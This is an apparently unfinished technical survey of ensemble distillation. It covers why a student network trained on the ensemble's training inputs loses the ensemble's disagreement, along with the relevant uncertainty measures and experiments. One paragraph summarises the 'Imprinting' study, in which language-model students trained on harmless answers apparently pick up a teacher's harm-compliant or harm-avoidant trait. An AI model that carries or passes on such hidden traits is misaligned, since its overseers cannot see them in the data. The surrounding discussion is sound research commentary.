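# Choosing the inputs for ensemble distillation so that the student keeps the ensemble's disagreement

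## Ensembles, their disagreement, and distillation

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models for the same task. In deep learning the models are neural networks, and in classification each network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of probabilities, one per class. The ensemble usually averages these lists. Averaging tends to raise accuracy, and for a long time that was the main reason to do it. But the lists also differ more on some inputs than on others, and a large difference is often a sign that the input is unlike the training data. A single network outputs only one list, so it doesn't provide this sign, and it often assigns a very high probability to one class on such inputs.

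An ensemble of five networks needs five times the memory and computation of a single network for every prediction. Engineers therefore often train a single network, the student, to imitate the ensemble, the teacher. This is called distillation. The student commonly ends up close to the ensemble in accuracy but tends to keep much less of the disagreement among its members. One large reason is that a student trained only on the ensemble's own training data sees inputs on which the members mostly agree. To address this, researchers have tried unlabeled data from other sources, small perturbations that make the members disagree more, mixed images, and predictions on data that the members never trained on.

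### Where the disagreement comes from

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the method that gave deep ensembles their name in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Every member has the same architecture and trains on the whole training set, but starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different order. Lakshminarayanan et al. recommend five members and average their probabilities to get the ensemble's prediction. They also tried bagging, which trains each member on its own random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

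A different random start is enough to make networks disagree because the training loss of a neural network has many local optima, and training from different starts ends in different ones. Two networks can then fit the training examples equally well while computing different functions. The labels constrain the networks only on the training examples, so two cat-and-dog classifiers that never differ on a clear photograph of a cat may give opposite answers for a photograph of a truck. In a toy regression problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining networks improved the uncertainty estimates most at points far from the data.

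In Bayesian statistics, one can also build an ensemble by drawing several sets of network weights from the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. The measures of disagreement work the same way for both kinds of ensemble.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deep ensembles are widely regarded as the empirical state of the art for uncertainty estimation, but that their training compute grows in proportion to the number of members. Applied work still uses the 2016 method almost unchanged. For example, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the members' probabilities.

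### Measuring it

The standard measure rests on entropy, which is a number for how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over K classes,

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

in units of nats. It is zero if one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, if all classes are equally likely. Now take M members with predictions p₁, …, p_M on one input, and let p̄ be their average. Then

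H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = knowledge uncertainty.

The first term, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the total uncertainty. The second, the expected entropy, is the average of the members' own entropies. It represents the uncertainty that the members share, which many authors call data uncertainty. The difference between the two terms is the uncertainty due to disagreement. It equals the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of member, which measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which member made the prediction.

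Suppose there are two classes, and one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) while another outputs (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Each member's prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the knowledge uncertainty is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both members instead output (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total uncertainty stay the same, but the expected entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the knowledge uncertainty is 0.

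Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, connect the two cases to overlapping classes and unfamiliar inputs. If classes overlap, as with a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, all members should be uncertain in the same way. If the input is unlike the training data, the members should make confident but different predictions. The formula does not guarantee this behavior. Andreas (2021) hypothesizes in an informal note that disagreement is not generally a useful sign of unfamiliar inputs. The note argues that if all members became better at recognizing such inputs, they would all output something close to uniform, and the disagreement would vanish where it should be largest. The note reports no experiment on this, but the arithmetic is right, as the (0.5, 0.5) case above shows.

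There is also some dispute over whether this decomposition is correct, since the literature contains many rival definitions. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that these definitions can be reconciled. They start from a loss function, evaluate the members' predictions in expectation under the members' own beliefs, and split the result as in a bias-variance decomposition. With log loss, the variance term is exactly the mutual information, and other losses yield other published measures. On this view, choosing a measure amounts to choosing a loss. This seems a sensible way to settle the matter, and log loss is the natural choice for classifiers that train on it.

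Two other measures turn up often. The first uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ).

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero if they are identical and grows as q puts little probability where p puts much. The mean pairwise KL divergence is its average over all ordered pairs of distinct members. For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the mean is 1.758 nats. Sharpening the same two members to (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999) raises it to 6.89, while the mutual information rises from 0.368 to 0.685, just under its limit of 0.693 for two members. Because the mean pairwise KL divergence has no upper limit, a single extremely confident member can dominate it. It also has no corresponding total to compare it with. Two members at (0.5, 0.5) and two members at (0.99, 0.01) both score zero, though the first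 pair is completely unsure and the second is nearly certain.

The agreement rate is a cruder measure. It is the probability that two distinct members predict the same label, usually averaged over a dataset. It is easy to compute and interpret, but it ignores the probabilities behind the labels. Members that predict (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) count as disagreeing, though their mutual information is about 0.0002 nats, while members that predict (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) count as agreeing.

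### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the term "knowledge distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where the motive was plain: a whole ensemble may be too expensive to serve to a large number of users. Their method uses the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion is the softmax function: exponentiate every score and divide by the sum. A temperature T divides the scores first. Write zₘ(x) for the logits of member m on input x, and s(x) for those of the student. The loss for an ensemble is then

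L = average over x in the transfer set of KL( (1/M) Σₘ softmax(zₘ(x)/T) ‖ softmax(s(x)/T) ).

The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the student trains to match the teacher. These inputs need no labels because the teacher supplies the targets.

Raising the temperature T makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006 at T = 1, and 0.522, 0.286 and 0.192 at T = 5. Papamakarios (2015), in the master's thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge*, explains that without a temperature the largest probability dominates the training signal, and the student learns little from the relative sizes of the small ones, which also contain information about what the teacher has learned. Malinin and colleagues point out that a high temperature also pulls the ensemble members' predictions toward the uniform distribution and so reduces the differences between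 them. Their own method lowers T back to 1 during training.

Many researchers mix this loss with the ordinary classification loss on true labels. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, used temperatures of 5, 6 and 20 for their three teacher-student pairs and gave the teacher's loss a weight of 0.9 or 0.95. The classification loss requires labels, so on invented inputs the student can learn only from the teacher's output.

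Two features of the loss explain most of the difficulty. First, it uses only the average of the members' predictions. The two ensembles in the worked example, one whose members disagree sharply and one whose members agree perfectly, therefore give the student the same target, (0.5, 0.5). A student trained on this average can at best reproduce the ensemble's total uncertainty. Second, the loss covers only inputs in the transfer set. If the members agree on all of those inputs, as they largely do on their own training data, even a student with a richer output has almost no disagreement to copy.

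Four kinds of student appear in the literature. The simplest, just described, matches the ensemble's mean prediction (mean distillation, or EnD). Malinin and colleagues proposed a second, ensemble distribution distillation (EnD²), in which the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. With two classes, a Dirichlet with parameters (100, 100) describes members that are all close to (0.5, 0.5), while one with parameters (1, 1) has the same mean but spreads the members evenly over every possible list. Their knowledge uncertainties are 0.0025 and 0.193 nats, respectively. Training maximizes the likelihood of the individual members' predictions, so the loss depends directly on their spread. In the third kind, one-to-one distillation, the student contains several small subnetworks on a shared body, and each subnetwork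 imitates one particular member. The fourth kind takes a random noise vector as an additional input. Each draw of noise gives a different prediction for the same image, and training makes these predictions, as a set, resemble those of the members. Each design has limits, and a Dirichlet in particular may be too simple to describe the predictions of real ensembles.

### Scoring the result

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is one of two practical tests of whether a student has kept something useful. A researcher takes inputs from the original task's test set and OOD inputs from another source, computes an uncertainty score for each (such as total uncertainty or knowledge uncertainty), and checks whether the OOD inputs score higher. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score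 than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With 100 inputs of each sort there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the OOD input scores higher in 9,000 of them. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it does not help anyone choose the threshold for raising an alarm. It can also change a great deal with the choice of OOD dataset.

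The other test concerns dataset shift, which is any mismatch between the distributions of the training data and the data the model is used on. OOD detection covers the extreme case, where the input often belongs to none of the classes. In milder cases the classes stay the same but the inputs change, for example because the photographs are blurred or come from a different camera. The model still has to make a prediction, and its confidence should fall along with its accuracy.

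Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model makes predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after predictions are sorted into bins by confidence. Each bin's gap is the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by its share of the predictions. If half of the predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half fall in a bin with a gap of 0.02, the ECE is 0.06. A model with a low ECE can still be useless. For example, a model that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) in a balanced two-class problem has an ECE of zero.

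The negative log-likelihood (NLL) detects that. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true label, and the useless model scores 0.693. A prediction that gave the true label 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 and one that gave it 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, so confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend the NLL because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no prediction scores better in expectation than the true probabilities. The NLL mixes accuracy and calibration into one number, so both metrics are useful.

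Papers often report the two metrics both before and after temperature scaling. Here the temperature is applied after training rather than in the distillation loss. The finished model's logits are divided by a single number, chosen to minimize the NLL on held-out data. For a single network, this changes the model's overall confidence but never the predicted class. Distillation can also shift overall confidence, since soft targets discourage extreme outputs, and a student can look better calibrated than its rival for that reason alone. If the student's advantage disappears after scaling, the rival could have matched it by tuning one number. If the advantage remains, the student is better at telling which inputs deserve confidence. The figures before scaling still matter to people who deploy a model without scaling it. The held-out data also usually resemble the training data, so a temperature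 that is right for them can be badly wrong for blurred images.

### Where synthetic transfer inputs began

Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced the idea of generating inputs for the student in *Model Compression* (2006), before the method was called distillation. Their teacher was a large ensemble of models of many different types, and their student was a single neural network. According to Papamakarios, they wanted a large unlabeled dataset for the ensemble to label, but inputs resembling the real ones were hard to obtain. They tried naive Bayes, a simple generative model that treats the features as independent within each class, and it did poorly. Their own method, MUNGE, makes new data points by combining and perturbing existing ones. As Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, MUNGE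 finds a table row's near neighbours in the training data, then replaces a feature's value with one drawn from a smoothed version of the neighbours' values. The 2006 work covered only two-class problems, and it aimed to produce a small, accurate model without considering the ensemble's disagreement.

Distilling on invented inputs can improve the student's accuracy, but the gains are uneven. Fakoor and colleagues compared several transfer sets on 30 tabular datasets. On the multiclass datasets, the best single model reached an average test accuracy of 80.80% without distillation, 81.39% with distillation on the training inputs alone, and 82.80% with MUNGE inputs. On the two-class datasets, MUNGE had no advantage over the training inputs (83.72% against 83.89%). Papamakarios distilled an ensemble of digit classifiers, accurate on 98.67% of test images, into networks with a tenth of the hidden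 units, and varied the source of the inputs, the loss function and the size of the training set. With the full training set and the cross-entropy loss, which is equivalent for training to the KL loss above at T = 1, real images gave about the same accuracy (97.46%) as images from a learned generator (97.60%), while pure Gaussian noise gave 91.98%. When he cut the available images to a tenth, generated images gave 96.64% and real ones 94.63%. With his other loss, which makes the student match the teacher's derivatives with respect to the input, real images did at least as well as generated ones at both sizes. So with the usual loss, invented inputs help most when real ones are scarce, and they have to look somewhat like the real ones.

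Liu and colleagues explain why distillation can use invented inputs. In ordinary supervised learning, an invented input is of doubtful value because nobody knows its true label. In distillation, the target is the teacher's function, which anyone with the teacher can evaluate at any input. They also describe two branches of distillation research. One follows the 2006 paper in making synthetic inputs, and the other follows Hinton and colleagues in reusing the teacher's training set. Reusing the training set is less work, and Liu and colleagues call it the more common choice.

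*Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues, 2015, often cited under the name Balan) was perhaps the first paper to choose inputs for the sake of uncertainty. The teacher was a set of networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior, and the student was meant to give reliable probabilities "especially away from the training data". Korattikara and colleagues recognized that the choice of inputs determines where the student will be accurate, so in a two-dimensional toy problem with 20 training points they drew the student's inputs at random from the square [−10, 10] × [−10, 10]. The best student nearly matched the sampled ensemble, with a KL divergence from a near-exact reference of 0.009, compared with 0.007 for the ensemble and 0.246 for an ordinary network.

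That student matched only the average prediction, so it could not have separated knowledge uncertainty from the rest. *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty* (Vadera, 2019) found that a student with the teacher's architecture may fall short once the posterior is more uncertain. The harder problem was dimension, because an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and random points cannot cover a 784-dimensional space. For the digits, Korattikara and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to training images whose pixel values run from 0 to about 2. The student's test error was 1.31%, close to the ensemble's 1.27% and below an ordinary network's 1.54%, but it recovered only a little over half of the ensemble's gain in log-likelihood. Noise that small is invisible, so the student in effect trained on the original training images.

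## Why students taught on training inputs lose the disagreement

Many students after *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* trained on exactly the images that their ensembles had trained on. The argument that such students lose the disagreement has three premises:

1. Members that fit their training set almost perfectly make almost the same predictions on it.
2. The distillation loss constrains the student only at the inputs in the transfer set.
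3. At other inputs, the student's own bias (the kind of function it tends to produce when the data leave a choice) does not recreate the members' disagreement.

If all this holds and the transfer set is the training set, the student copies members' predictions that hardly differ from one another, so its own predictions hardly differ on any input. The claim about the loss follows from its formula. The claims about the members' fit and the student's bias are empirical, and the evidence on the student's bias is more mixed.

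### How far the members agree on their training data

A close fit leaves the members little room to differ. Training on a labeled photograph raises the probability of the true class, and after enough training every member puts that probability close to 1. Suppose each member gives the true class at least 1 − ε. Then the average prediction p̄ does too, and with K classes its entropy obeys

H(p̄) ≤ −(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln(ε / (K − 1)).

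Knowledge uncertainty is part of that entropy, so it has the same upper limit. With 100 classes and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.102 nats, while the entropy of an unconstrained prediction can reach 4.605 nats. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.0125 nats.

High training accuracy alone does not give a limit this tight. In a two-class problem, one member may give the true class a probability of 0.6 and another 0.99. Both classify the input correctly, but their knowledge uncertainty is 0.143 nats. The members also need a low loss on the training set.

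Penso, Achituve and Fetaya (*Functional Ensemble Distillation*, 2022) measured the effect on three standard sets of small photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and STL-10 (10 classes, with only 500 labeled training images each). For each dataset, they drew 120 networks from an approximate Bayesian posterior and computed the agreement rate.

| Dataset | Agreement on training images | Agreement on test images |
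|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 97.53% | 71.97% |
| STL-10 | 98.23% | 87.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.85% | 86.08% |

On CIFAR-100, two members differ on about 2.5% of the training images and 28% of the test images, an elevenfold gap. The gap is about sevenfold on STL-10 but less than twofold on CIFAR-10, because the CIFAR-10 members did not fit their training set very closely. Two of them disagree on about 8% of the training images. Whenever two members disagree, at least one is wrong, so the average member must have misclassified at least 4% of the images it trained on. The ensemble still classified 99.97% of those images correctly because averaging the 120 networks removed nearly all of these errors.

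Penso and colleagues note that their sampling method gives slightly more diversity on the training set than ordinary training does, so the members of an ordinary deep ensemble should agree more closely there. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary deep ensembles in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*. They argue that members with enough capacity all reach near-zero training error, which makes their outputs on the training set nearly identical. They also show the predictions of eight networks on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images, and the eight lists of probabilities look almost the same.

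In an ensemble of four networks, Nam and colleagues measured a mean pairwise KL divergence of 0.022 on the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.225 on the test images. This tenfold gap is much wider than the one Penso and colleagues found on the same dataset, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

The test images in both studies come from the same source as the training images. The members agree on the training images because they trained on those particular images, and they differ on new photographs of the same kind. A student can therefore miss disagreement on ordinary inputs as well as on unfamiliar ones.

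### What a student does where it has no target

Two students with the same outputs on the transfer set have the same distillation loss, however much their outputs differ on other inputs. Which student training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer.

Ensemble members can agree on every training input and still disagree elsewhere. For example, an ensemble might have two members that output a number instead of class probabilities, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x². If the training points are x = 0 and x = 1, with correct outputs 0 and 1, both members fit them exactly. But their outputs differ by |x(1 − x)|, which is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and 2 at x = 2.

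Suppose the student predicts this gap as |a·x(1 − x)|, where a is a number that training adjusts. If the transfer set is the training set, the prediction is 0 at both points whatever the value of a. The gradient of the loss with respect to a is therefore zero, and a keeps its initial value. A student that started with a = 0 predicts perfect agreement everywhere, while one that started with a = 5 predicts a gap of 10 at x = 2.

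If we add x = 0.5 to the transfer set, the student has to output 0.25 there, which forces a = 1 and makes its output at x = 2 exactly 2. One extra input inside the range of the training data is enough to teach the student the disagreement far outside that range.

A student of a different form, one that interpolates linearly between its transfer points and stays constant beyond the outermost ones, gets much less from the same input. With transfer points at 0, 0.5 and 1, it is right at those three points and roughly right between them. At x = 0.25 it outputs 0.125, where the true gap is 0.1875. At x = 2 it outputs 0, where the true gap is 2. More points between 0 and 1 would not change that, because the gap at x = 1 is 0 and the student outputs the same value for every larger x. It needs a transfer point at x = 2 to be right there, and even then it outputs 2 at x = 3, where the members differ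 by 6.

The first student succeeds because its formula happens to have the same form as the true gap. Real networks probably fall somewhere between the two students, and nobody can say in advance where. A student that shares the teachers' architecture may have a better chance of extending their disagreement correctly, since similar networks tend to behave similarly where data is missing. But in both versions of the example, the training points alone gave the student no information about the gap.

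Two experiments with images measured how much disagreement students keep. Nam and colleagues used one-to-one distillation to train a BatchEnsemble with four subnetworks from four teachers. In a BatchEnsemble, the subnetworks share one weight matrix per layer, and each multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix of its own. That matrix takes little memory to store because it is the product of two vectors. After distillation on the CIFAR-10 training images, the subnetworks' mean pairwise KL divergence on test images was 0.008, about 28 times smaller than the teachers' 0.225. The same student trained without a teacher reached 0.014.

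Random differences between the student's subnetworks produced a little disagreement, and distillation on the training images reduced it. A plausible reason is that softened targets constrain the score of every class, while a true label leaves the scores of the wrong classes fairly free. Some of the shortfall comes from the architecture, since subnetworks that share nearly all their weights cannot differ much. When Nam and colleagues distilled the same student on images perturbed to provoke disagreement, its disagreement rose to 0.024, three times higher but only about a tenth of the teachers'.

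Penso and colleagues used a student that takes random noise as an extra input. With only the CIFAR-100 training images as a transfer set, two draws of noise gave the same label on 97.58% of test images, while the ensemble's members agreed on 71.97%. The student's rate on test images is almost exactly the ensemble's rate on training images, 97.53%, as one would expect if the student had learned how much the members differ on training images and applied this everywhere. The STL-10 student, at 97.18%, was also much closer to the ensemble's training figure than to its test figure. The student's design may again be part of the cause, since Penso and colleagues found that such a network gives nearly the same output on every draw when too little noise is injected. The inputs matter as well, because changing only the transfer set, to mixed images, considerably lowered the CIFAR-100 student's agreement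 rate.

### Holes in the map: the three spirals

Malinin and colleagues drew their Dirichlet student's uncertainty as a map over two-dimensional inputs and looked for places where it was wrong. Their dataset has three classes, each a spiral arm that runs outward from a common center. The arms get farther apart and noisier toward the outside, and the noise makes the classes overlap. The researchers trained 100 networks from different random starts on 1,000 points per class and distilled the ensemble on the same points.

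The student classified nearly as well as the ensemble, misclassifying 12.47% of the test points compared with 12.37% for the ensemble and 13.21% for an average single network. It also reproduced the data uncertainty and, near the spirals, separated it correctly from knowledge uncertainty. But in some regions far from any training point, the student's knowledge uncertainty was low, so someone relying on it there would mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones.

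Malinin and colleagues then sampled points from a thick ring around the spirals and added them to the transfer set with the ensemble's predictions. With these inputs, the student's map came to resemble the ensemble's, and its accuracy barely fell. The student's error rose from 12.47% to 12.50%, which is one more mistake in a test set of 3,000 points. The error of a student that matched only the average prediction rose from 12.39% to 12.41%.

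This is the clearest evidence for the argument, because only the transfer set changed, while the network, the loss and the teachers stayed the same. The student evidently could represent the ensemble's disagreement far from the data, but it lacked inputs that showed it. The low values appeared as holes in a map that was otherwise roughly right, so the student's bias did extend the disagreement to some regions where it had no target. It did so unreliably, and nothing in its outputs marked the regions where it had failed.

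However, the remedy depends on the data being low-dimensional. A few thousand points can cover a ring around a two-dimensional dataset, but a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so sampling in every direction around a set of such images is impractical. The comparison of maps is also only visual, covers one artificial dataset, and includes no score for how well the student's uncertainty matches the ensemble's.

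### Traces of disagreement in the training targets

The argument depends on the members making practically identical predictions on a training image. The predictions are never exactly identical, and raising the temperature can magnify the differences. Suppose two members have logits of (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) for the same image. At T = 1, both give the first class a probability of 0.9996, and the KL divergence between them is 0.0006 nats. At T = 5, both give it 0.748, and the divergence is 0.020 nats, 34 times higher. A moderate temperature can therefore magnify the differences between members that agree, although a high one shrinks the differences between members that confidently contradict each other.

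These small differences could teach the student something about other inputs. If one member gives a cat image a small probability of being a dog and another gives it a small probability of being a fox, the two will probably also differ on animals that are hard to tell apart. Softened targets on the training images may then serve the same purpose as the point x = 0.5 in the example above, provided the student extends them to other inputs in the right way.

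Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give some evidence for this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They distilled an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-100 and measured how often the student predicted the same label as the ensemble on test images. With a temperature of 4 and only the standard crops and flips of the training images, the student matched the ensemble on 84.5% of test images. The best of several stronger ways to alter the training images raised this to only 86%. They judged the benefit of altering the images small next to that of raising the temperature, which adds no new inputs.

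But they measured the match with the ensemble's average prediction on ordinary images, and a student can improve on that measure without acquiring any disagreement. Nam and colleagues used a temperature of 4 throughout training on CIFAR-10, and their student's subnetworks still ended at a divergence of 0.008. A high temperature is also not always suitable. On CIFAR-100, they found that a temperature of 4 did not suit their larger networks and used 1, which gave the best NLL on validation data.

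*Imprinting* (2026) takes the same idea much further in language models by testing whether a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that never display it. The three teachers are a base model, a version that accepts harmful requests and a version that avoids harm. The students train only on the teachers' correct answers to the same science and mathematics questions, from a pool of 16,364, and these answers contain no harmful requests or refusals. If the students respond differently to harmful requests, the difference must have come through the wording and reasoning of harmless answers. According to its subtitle, the paper concludes that distillation can shift student behavior.

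This is only a loose analogy for ensembles of classifiers, because a page of step-by-step reasoning can carry many more traces of its author than a list of ten probabilities concentrated almost entirely on one class. The analogy still helps us state the claim about the loss accurately. The loss compares the student with the teacher only at the transfer inputs, but the resulting weight changes affect the student's outputs everywhere. Whether those changes bring the student closer to the teacher at other inputs depends on the student's inductive bias and has to be tested by experiment.

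The argument also weakens if the members do not fit their training data closely, since some disagreement then remains there for the student to copy. In the CIFAR-10 ensemble of Penso and colleagues, for example, the members differ on 8% of the training images. The same probably happens wherever the dataset is very large or the labels are noisy. Yet the student they distilled from this ensemble, on the training images alone, gave the same label across noise draws on 99.16% of test images, losing even the disagreement in its targets. Leftover disagreement in the training set is therefore probably necessary for a student taught only on that set, but it was far from sufficient in this experiment.

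### Detection that improves without extra inputs

The most awkward result for this argument comes from the same paper as the spirals. Malinin and colleagues distilled ensembles of 100 image classifiers into Dirichlet students and tested whether the students could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and scene photographs from LSUN as the unfamiliar ones, a single network's total uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.756, and the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty gave 0.884. A student distilled on the CIFAR-100 training images alone reached 0.838, nearly two thirds of the way from the single network to the ensemble. Adding unlabeled images from another dataset raised the student's score to 0.865.

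The student did better than an ordinary network, which it should not have done if it had lost all the disagreement. A student that matched only the average prediction scored 0.738, slightly worse than an ordinary network. The gain therefore seems to come from the part of the loss that depends on the spread of the members' predictions, which suggests that the training images carried some usable disagreement.

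The gain was uneven, however. When the unfamiliar inputs came from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, the CIFAR-100 student again recovered about 60% of the ensemble's advantage. The CIFAR-10 student scored 0.922 against LSUN, compared with 0.913 for a single network and 0.944 for the ensemble, but its lead over the single network is within the variation between runs. Against TinyImageNet it scored 0.888, no better than a single network's 0.889. Penso and colleagues also trained Dirichlet students, using different networks and teachers. They left the student trained without auxiliary data out of their OOD detection comparison because it performed poorly.

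I think a student can lose most of the ensemble's disagreement and still detect unfamiliar images better than a single network does.

AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a student whose knowledge uncertainty is 0.001 nats on every familiar image and 0.002 on every unfamiliar one has a perfect AUROC, although it has lost nearly all of the ensemble's disagreement. The training images may well teach such a ranking. The members differ slightly more on the odd or ambiguous ones, and a student that links odd images with more disagreement will often rank unfamiliar images correctly. The claim about the student's bias is therefore too strong if it means that the student recovers none of the disagreement. The student recovers some of the ranking, to a degree that varies with the dataset and the networks, and much less of the disagreement's size.

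### Students that miss the teacher even on the transfer set

We have assumed so far that the student matches its targets on every input that has them. Stanton and colleagues tested this assumption. They distinguish a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match its teacher's. Their main measure of fidelity is the share of images on which student and teacher predict the same label.

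In an easy case, a student given enough inputs can copy its teacher closely, including its mistakes. A small digit classifier trained on only 200 images was about 85% accurate. It was distilled into a network with the same architecture, using 60,000 digits plus up to 697,932 other handwritten characters, and the student matched it on over 99% of test images.

The same approach brought limited gains on CIFAR-100, where Stanton and colleagues used a larger network as both teacher and student and enlarged the transfer set with images from a generative model. The student's agreement with the teacher on test images rose but stayed below 80%. Their agreement on the transfer set fell to 95% with 50,000 generated images, and to 60% with a combination of rotations, vertical flips and color changes.

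To find out why students fail to match their teachers, Stanton and colleagues gave a student the same architecture as its single teacher, so that the teacher's own weights were an exact solution. The student matched the teacher on 78.95% of the transfer set after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. Another optimizer did worse. They then started the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, training ended in a different and worse optimum, but at 37.5% the student found the teacher's solution and matched it almost perfectly. Ordinary distillation starts from random weights, so it behaves like the failed runs. They conclude that the main obstacle is optimization, and they found similarly low fidelity with a different architecture, with ImageNet and with a text classification task.

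Later work has found the same shortfall in other settings. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that a student with its teacher's architecture never fully matches the teacher, across datasets of many sizes, and that students that match more closely also gain more from distillation. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), distillation raised a 3-billion-parameter language model's agreement with its teacher from 54.28% to 58.01% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 51.28% to 55.18% on another. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses instead of single next words, and argues that distillation adds systematic distortions of its own, however good the teacher is. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) concludes that developers should report what a student has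 lost and stop treating a retained score as sufficient evidence of success. The spiral student illustrates the problem, since its error rate did not reveal the holes.

Stanton and colleagues also tested whether better inputs would help. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained ensembles on one half and distilled them on that half, the unseen half or both. Students taught on the unseen half matched the ensemble more closely and were better calibrated than those taught on the ensemble's own half, but they were less accurate. Students taught on both halves combined these advantages, but the best match was still only about 85%. Stanton and colleagues infer from this result and the small benefit of altered images that the choice of transfer data is not the main reason for poor fidelity.

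That inference holds for what they measured, the match with a teacher's single or averaged prediction on ordinary test images, but it does not extend to disagreement. Even a perfect optimizer would give the student no disagreement if its targets contained none, so preserving disagreement requires better inputs, whether or not the choice of inputs is the main obstacle to fidelity. The result does add a second way to fail, since a student may receive targets that contain plenty of disagreement and still not fit them. Inputs from outside the teachers' training set make this more likely, because the teachers' predictions there are softer and, as Stanton and colleagues found, harder to match.

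The harder inputs can still help. The combined rotations, flips and color changes gave the worst match on the transfer set, but a better match on test images than some milder alterations that the student had fitted more closely. Random noise and images from other distributions made the student worse than the baseline on every metric that Stanton and colleagues used. They computed all of these metrics on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, so the results don't show how such inputs affect the student on unfamiliar data.

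## Adding unlabeled inputs from other datasets

In the spiral experiment, a ring of invented points was enough to correct the student's map. Photographs have too many dimensions for that, so researchers add real, unlabeled photographs from another dataset (the auxiliary data) to the transfer set. They hope the ensemble members will disagree about the new images, which would give the student disagreement to learn.

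### How the ensemble labels the new images

Malinin and colleagues trained the ensemble on the labeled training set as usual. They then ran every member on each training image and each auxiliary image and stored the logits. Finally, they mixed the two sets and trained the student on the stored logits, with the same loss for every image and no indication of which set it came from.

For a Dirichlet student, the loss on one image is

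−ln Γ(α₀) + Σ_c ln Γ(α_c) − (1/M) Σₘ Σ_c (α_c − 1) ln pₘ(c),

where α_c is the student's output for class c, α₀ is the sum of these outputs, pₘ(c) is the probability that member m gives to class c, and Γ is the gamma function. The members' predictions enter only through the average of their log probabilities, but this is enough to separate two ensembles that mean distillation cannot tell apart. Members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have an average log probability of −1.204 for each class. The Dirichlet that fits them best has parameters of about (0.65, 0.65), which favors the two extremes. Two members at (0.5, 0.5) have an average of −0.693, and the best fit is an ever narrower peak at (0.5, 0.5).

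Malinin and colleagues mixed each prediction with a uniform distribution of weight 0.0001, because a probability that the computer rounds to zero has no logarithm. They also started training at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1, and found that the initial temperature had to be at least 5. On training images, the members put nearly all the probability on one class, while an untrained Dirichlet student puts most of its probability near the uniform prediction. Without a high initial temperature, the two overlap too little for training to get started.

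The procedure takes much less compute than training the ensemble. With 50,000 training images, 50,000 auxiliary images, 100 members and 100 classes, it requires 10 million forward passes, and the stored logits fill about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Malinin and colleagues found that students distilled from 20 members were about as good as students distilled from 100, but those distilled from five were worse.

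### Prior Networks and outlier exposure

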